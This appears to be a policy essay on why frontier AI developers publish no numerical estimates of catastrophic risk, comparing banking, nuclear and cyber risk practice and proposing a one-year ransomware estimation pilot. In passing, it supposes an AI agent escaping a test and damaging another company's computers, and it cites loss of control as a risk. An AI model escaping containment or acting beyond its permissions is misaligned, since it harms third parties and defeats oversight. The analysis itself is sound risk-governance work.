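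For harms like these, a developer can't substitute insurance for prevention. It could still buy cover for smaller incidents with similar causes, such as an agent escaping a test and damaging another company's computers. An insurer that charged more after each escape would give the developer a reason to improve containment, which might also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. But the premium would reflect only the cost of the smaller incidents, so the developer would need a separate estimate of the catastrophic risk to decide how much more to spend on reducing it.

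## Why frontier AI developers have not adopted these methods

Frontier AI developers do estimate some risks numerically. Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, uses value at risk to estimate how much it could lose from changes in interest rates. At the end of 2025, it estimated a 5% chance that its investments would lose more than $162 million in a day. It also calculated that a 10% fall in share prices would reduce the value of the listed shares it owns by $631 million.

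In the same annual report, Alphabet describes its cyber risk entirely in words. Its teams log security incidents, a working group reviews the significant ones, and senior managers decide which to disclose. Microsoft does much the same in its report for the year to June 2026. Microsoft's staff assess its main risks twice a year and record the "priority and status" of each, but it publishes no estimate of expected cyber loss. The company has the skills to calculate one, since it values some employees' share awards with a Monte Carlo model.

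### Comparing industries

Two annual reports are limited evidence, and they show only what the companies publish. Either company may estimate its cyber losses privately, for instance when it buys insurance. Developers may also have unpublished estimates of catastrophic risk. The evidence that Anthropic has none is weak. METR reviewed a nearly complete version of one Anthropic risk report and had no overall figure to check. According to GovAI, Anthropic also shares its unredacted reports with ordinary cleared staff, so many employees would know of any estimate in them. A small team could still have made an estimate separately.

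A comparison between industries is more informative.

| Risk | Records of large losses | Do regulators ask for estimates? | Who bears most of the harm? | Do companies make them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading losses | Good | Yes | The bank | Yes |
| Banks' operational losses, before the reform | Poor | Yes, for banks using their own models | Mostly the bank | Yes |
| Damage to a reactor core | Very poor | Yes | The public | Yes |
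| Companies' cyber losses | Poor | No | The company and its customers | Some do |
| Catastrophes caused by AI | None | No | The public | Almost none publish any |

In these five cases, whether companies quantified their risks corresponds more closely to whether regulators demanded it than to the quality of the records or who the victims were. Five cases can't prove a cause, and JPMorgan calculated value at risk before any regulator required it. But the comparison is a useful check on explanations of why AI developers haven't adopted these methods.

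### Too little data and too little time

Developers mostly say that it is too early to adopt these methods. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the risks are not yet well understood, and the Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds harder to apply reliably than capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe some of the practical problems. A small change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's test results, and testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. There is also little guidance on how to turn a test result into an input for a risk model.

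Missing data does not seem to be the main obstacle, because developers could at least publish figures where they have data. For example, they can measure how often people get past their safeguards by hiring testers to try, yet SaferAI found that no company had set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse. Nuclear engineers also had no meltdowns of large reactors to learn from, but the Reactor Safety Study still proved useful.

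The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty, since developers may replace a model within months. A developer could still finish an estimate in time for each risk report, because SaferAI's expert panel took eight weeks and Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Keeping the estimate valid is harder, since a more capable model may do something the experts never considered. Poor data and fast progress are good reasons to expect very wide ranges, but they do not explain why developers publish no ranges.

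### What the law requires

Alphabet's annual report suggests a simpler explanation, which is that companies publish risk figures only when rules require them. American securities rules require large listed companies to publish quantitative information about market risk, and value at risk is one of the permitted methods. For cyber risk, the rules require only a description of how the company manages it. Alphabet's report gives figures for market risk and a description for cyber risk.

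This comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because interest rates also produce far more data than cyber attacks. Nuclear accidents and banks' operational losses are better tests, because large losses are rare in both. Banks modelled their operational losses when the Basel rules gave them a reason to. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operator of every American plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most operators used the methods of the Reactor Safety Study.

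No comparable rule obliges a frontier AI developer to state a probability.

| Instrument | What developers must do, or have promised | Is a probability compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Estimate risks, set criteria for accepting them, and explain release decisions | No, a verbal rating is enough |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for internal use | No |
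| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Arrange internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No, the whole accord is voluntary |

The EU code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a number. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a developer must estimate its risks but may choose the format. It could give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or rate the risk "moderate". The California law applies to large developers and normally requires a summary every three months. GovAI considers Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with both the California law and the EU code, even though the reports state their conclusions in words.

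The EU code also requires developers to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, safeguards that fail and models that improve after the tests. With a risk threshold of 1 in 50,000 and a tenfold margin, a developer would have to keep its risk estimate below 1 in 500,000. A developer can also add a margin to a capability threshold, for example by acting at a test score of 50% instead of 60%, but nobody can say how much those ten points reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the margin.

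The best-supported explanation is that no rule requires developers to estimate risk quantitatively. But that doesn't explain why no developer has volunteered an estimate, when some have voluntarily adopted safety policies and outside testing.

### Harm to other people

A developer has less reason to measure a loss it will never have to pay for. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion, roughly the value CBS News reports investors may put on Anthropic. Its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an epidemic that does $25 trillion of harm. A safeguard that halves this chance costs $200 million a year.

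benefit to everyone = 0.5 × 0.0001 × $25 trillion = $1.25 billion a year

benefit to the owners = 0.5 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $50 million a year

The safeguard is clearly worth its price to society, but the owners would lose money on it because their losses cannot exceed the company's value. A careful estimate would only measure harm that they do not pay for.

If companies considered only the losses their owners bear, they would measure those losses carefully and neglect everyone else's. Alphabet's figures for its investments fit that prediction, but the lack of figures for its own cyber losses does not. Developers also spend more on safety than their owners' narrow interest would suggest. Anthropic's trial safety case, for example, took six months. The imbalance between public and private losses probably weakens the motive to produce estimates, and it is a strong reason not to let companies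 set their own risk limits.

### Lawsuits and publicity

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, and that a safety incident at any frontier developer could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic did not say that these risks stop it from publishing probabilities, but that is a reasonable inference given how American courts judge negligence.

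Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of enabling a $50 billion cyber attack. A filter that halves the chance would cost $1 million a year and prevent an average of $2.5 million a year in harm. If the developer rejects the filter and the attack happens, the victims' lawyers can show a jury the company's own calculation. Without that calculation, they would have to establish the probability themselves.

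Ford's experience shows that the public can react badly to such a calculation. In a 1973 analysis for the federal car safety regulator, Ford estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would cost $137 million and bring $49.5 million in benefits, valuing each avoided death at $200,000. When a magazine published the analysis in 1977, it became a symbol of corporate callousness. Few readers noticed that it also covered other manufacturers' cars, or that the value per life came from the regulator.

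Fear of lawsuits may discourage AI companies from publishing risk figures for their own products, but it has not stopped Anthropic from discussing catastrophe in general. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Neither statement gives the likelihood that a particular Anthropic model will hurt anyone. A general warning can even protect a company, because investors cannot later claim that it hid the danger. Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from making private estimates, since courts can order them to hand over internal documents.

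Verbal ratings carry legal risk too. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with a documented estimate could more easily use that exemption than one that wrote "low" without showing how it reached the rating. A developer with an estimate could also share it with a regulator in confidence, much as banks show their models to supervisors.

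### Competitors who publish nothing

A developer that publishes a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe may look more dangerous than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's true risk is higher. Anthropic used a similar argument about safeguards when it gave up its promise to limit absolute risk whatever its rivals did, but critics, not Anthropic, have applied the argument to published probabilities. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also warned investors in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. The blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

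If the argument is right, a company that discloses more than its rivals will suffer, and they will not copy it. Anthropic's risk reports are a partial test. GovAI wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He attributes the slower growth mainly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. Disclosure does not seem to have driven many customers away, although a numerical risk estimate might alarm them more than the word "low".

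The history of safety policies is also encouraging, because eleven other companies followed Anthropic's example. The example alone may not have been enough, though, since governments helped by asking for commitments at the Seoul summit. If competition is the obstacle, a rule that applied to every developer would remove it, because no company would stand out by publishing.

### Safety researchers and risk departments

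Large companies employ people to model losses, but these people may never work with the researchers who test AI models. The two professions also use different language. Ziosi and colleagues note that "threat modelling" in cyber security means finding dangers to a system, whereas AI safety researchers sometimes use the term for the dangers that a system poses to society. They also describe the safety practices emerging at AI developers as only partly aligned with established risk management.

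Microsoft's risk department follows ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, and Alphabet's treasury staff use value at risk. Having such staff has not been enough to give Microsoft and Google more quantitative AI policies than younger firms. SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest overall score of the twelve companies it rated, and none of them did well on numerical risk tolerance. The risk staff and the people who write the AI policies may rarely work together, or experience with interest rates may be of little use for estimating the risk of bioterrorism.

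People outside the companies cannot easily tell whether the main obstacle to adopting these methods is that loss modellers and safety researchers work in separate departments. A developer could test this with little effort by moving two or three loss modellers to its safety team for a few months. If their estimates were no better than the researchers' own, the separation would not be the main problem.

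### Fear of the answer

Some critics suspect that developers avoid estimates because they could not defend the results. Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to be alarming, and some employees' personal estimates already are. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%. If that risk were divided equally among five developers, each would account for about 1 in 475 per year, more than 100 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 50,000 for events with 1,000 or more deaths.

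A company that published an estimate of unacceptably high risk would have to stop or explain why it was continuing. Anthropic's current policy allows for continuing with an explanation, though GovAI expects such a report to provoke a weaker reaction than a pause would.

Fear of the answer explains the whole industry's behavior less convincingly. Companies with less capable models should get much lower estimates and could use them to advertise their safety. Cohere's models are well behind the leaders', yet it had the lowest score in SaferAI's survey. Staff members' most alarming figures also include the danger from future systems. A developer could believe both that its current model adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 this year and that the technology as a whole may end in disaster. Fear may therefore explain the lack of official estimates for superintelligence better than the lack of estimates for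 this year's models.

### False precision

Some reasons for avoiding numbers are not self-interested. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and seem more exact than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget. For example, an annual risk of 0.013% looks like a measurement even if it comes from nine experts' guesses.

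A developer can avoid most of this false precision by rounding its estimate and publishing the range. Few people would mistake "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" for a precise figure. Alphabet cautions that its value at risk figure is an estimate and is "not intended to represent actual losses". A verbal rating such as "low" does not convey uncertainty any better than a numerical range.

The objection still applies when people remember only the middle of the range. A developer could reduce this problem by saying what it would do at each end. If it would release the model at a risk of 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in 1,000, readers can see that the estimate is too uncertain to determine whether to release it.

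### Figures adjusted until they pass

A fixed limit gives a company a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Suppose an honest estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 50,000. If three of the factors have wide ranges, the developer could halve each one, and each change might look reasonable on its own, but together they would lower the estimate to 1 in 80,000.

Managers and engineers can estimate the same risk very differently, as they did for NASA's space shuttle. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in the loss of a shuttle. The managers may have sincerely believed their estimate, but they also had strong motives to believe it.

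Thresholds without numbers are open to the same pressure. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A reviewer who suspects a developer has manipulated a numerical estimate can at least check each factor and recalculate the total. The developer can make this easier by choosing its method and limit before it sees the result, and by recording every later change.

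Outside review helps only if the reviewer is independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block unfavourable findings. Proposed remedies include paying for audits from a shared fund, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation, and giving auditors a legal right to publish criticism. Even with all three remedies in place, the banks' experience is a good reason not to base a release decision on an estimate alone.

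### Attention to what people can count

A company that measures some risks may neglect the others. Cyber losses can be measured in dollars, but discrimination and the erosion of trust have no obvious unit, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of loss of control. If a safety team reports $50 million in expected cyber damage and leaves the line for loss of control blank, managers may spend the whole budget on cyber security.

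The team can reduce this danger by listing the unmeasured risks beside the measured ones and reserving part of the budget for them. It can also give a very wide range for loss of control instead of leaving a blank. Policies without numbers have gaps too. GovAI notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its policy, without explaining why in the new policy.

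For some harms, a firm prohibition is more appropriate than a probability estimate. Many people would object to any "acceptable" rate of illegal discrimination, for example. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that rights violations, economic damage and deaths can meaningfully be added together. A developer should estimate the harms for which likelihood and severity matter to the decision, and keep fixed rules for the rest.

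### A first-year programme

A developer could test these methods on one scenario without waiting for a new law. Ransomware attacks on small companies would be a sensible choice. They are far from the worst harm an AI model could cause, but they happen often, and SaferAI has already built a risk model for them and consulted human experts.

| Months | Task | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the scenario, the decision and the rule for making it | Staff time |
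| 2 to 5 | Estimate each factor with a range and consult experts | About $10,000 for a panel of nine |
| 6 to 7 | Give an outside reviewer the estimate and the evidence | Depends on the reviewer |
| 8 | Make the decision and publish the reasons | Cost of the safeguard, if adopted |
| 12 | Compare the predictions with what happened | Testers' fees and staff time |

SaferAI's panel cost $10,000, and GovAI's worm survey cost roughly $15,000 in respondent fees. The developer would probably spend much more on staff time than on experts.

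Suppose a company is deciding whether to check customers' identities before they can use a model's most advanced hacking abilities. The checks would cost $4 million a year and halve the harm from ransomware. In the first month, before anyone has made an estimate, the company's managers agree to introduce the checks if the expected saving to the company and to victims is greater than the cost.

The team then estimates that criminals will try to use the model in 20,000 attacks a year, that safeguards fail to stop 20% of them from getting help, that this help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and that a successful attack costs the victim $0.5 million:

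20,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × $0.5m = $20m a year

If the team is 90% confident that each input is within a factor of two of its estimate, and the errors are lognormal and independent, the 90% range for the total is $5 million to $80 million. The average is about $28 million, so the checks would save about $14 million a year, and the company should introduce them. If the errors share a cause, the range widens to about $1 million to $320 million, but the average saving is still well above the cost.

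An outside reviewer should see the data behind each factor and be free to publish a different estimate. Anthropic argues that wider outside review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. One review of one scenario would be a manageable start. If the reviewer's range led to a different decision, the managers would have to explain publicly why they preferred their own range.

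The team should also write down predictions that it can check by the end of the year, such as how many accounts it will close for ransomware and how often its safeguards will fail. To check the second prediction, outside testers could make 200 realistic attempts to get help with an attack. The team's estimate implies that about 40 will succeed. If 90 succeed, the safeguards fail 45% of the time, and the central estimate for the existing safeguards rises from $20 million to $45 million a year. If 38 succeed, the team has good evidence for its estimate of one of the four factors and can spend the second year on the number of attackers, which is much harder to observe.
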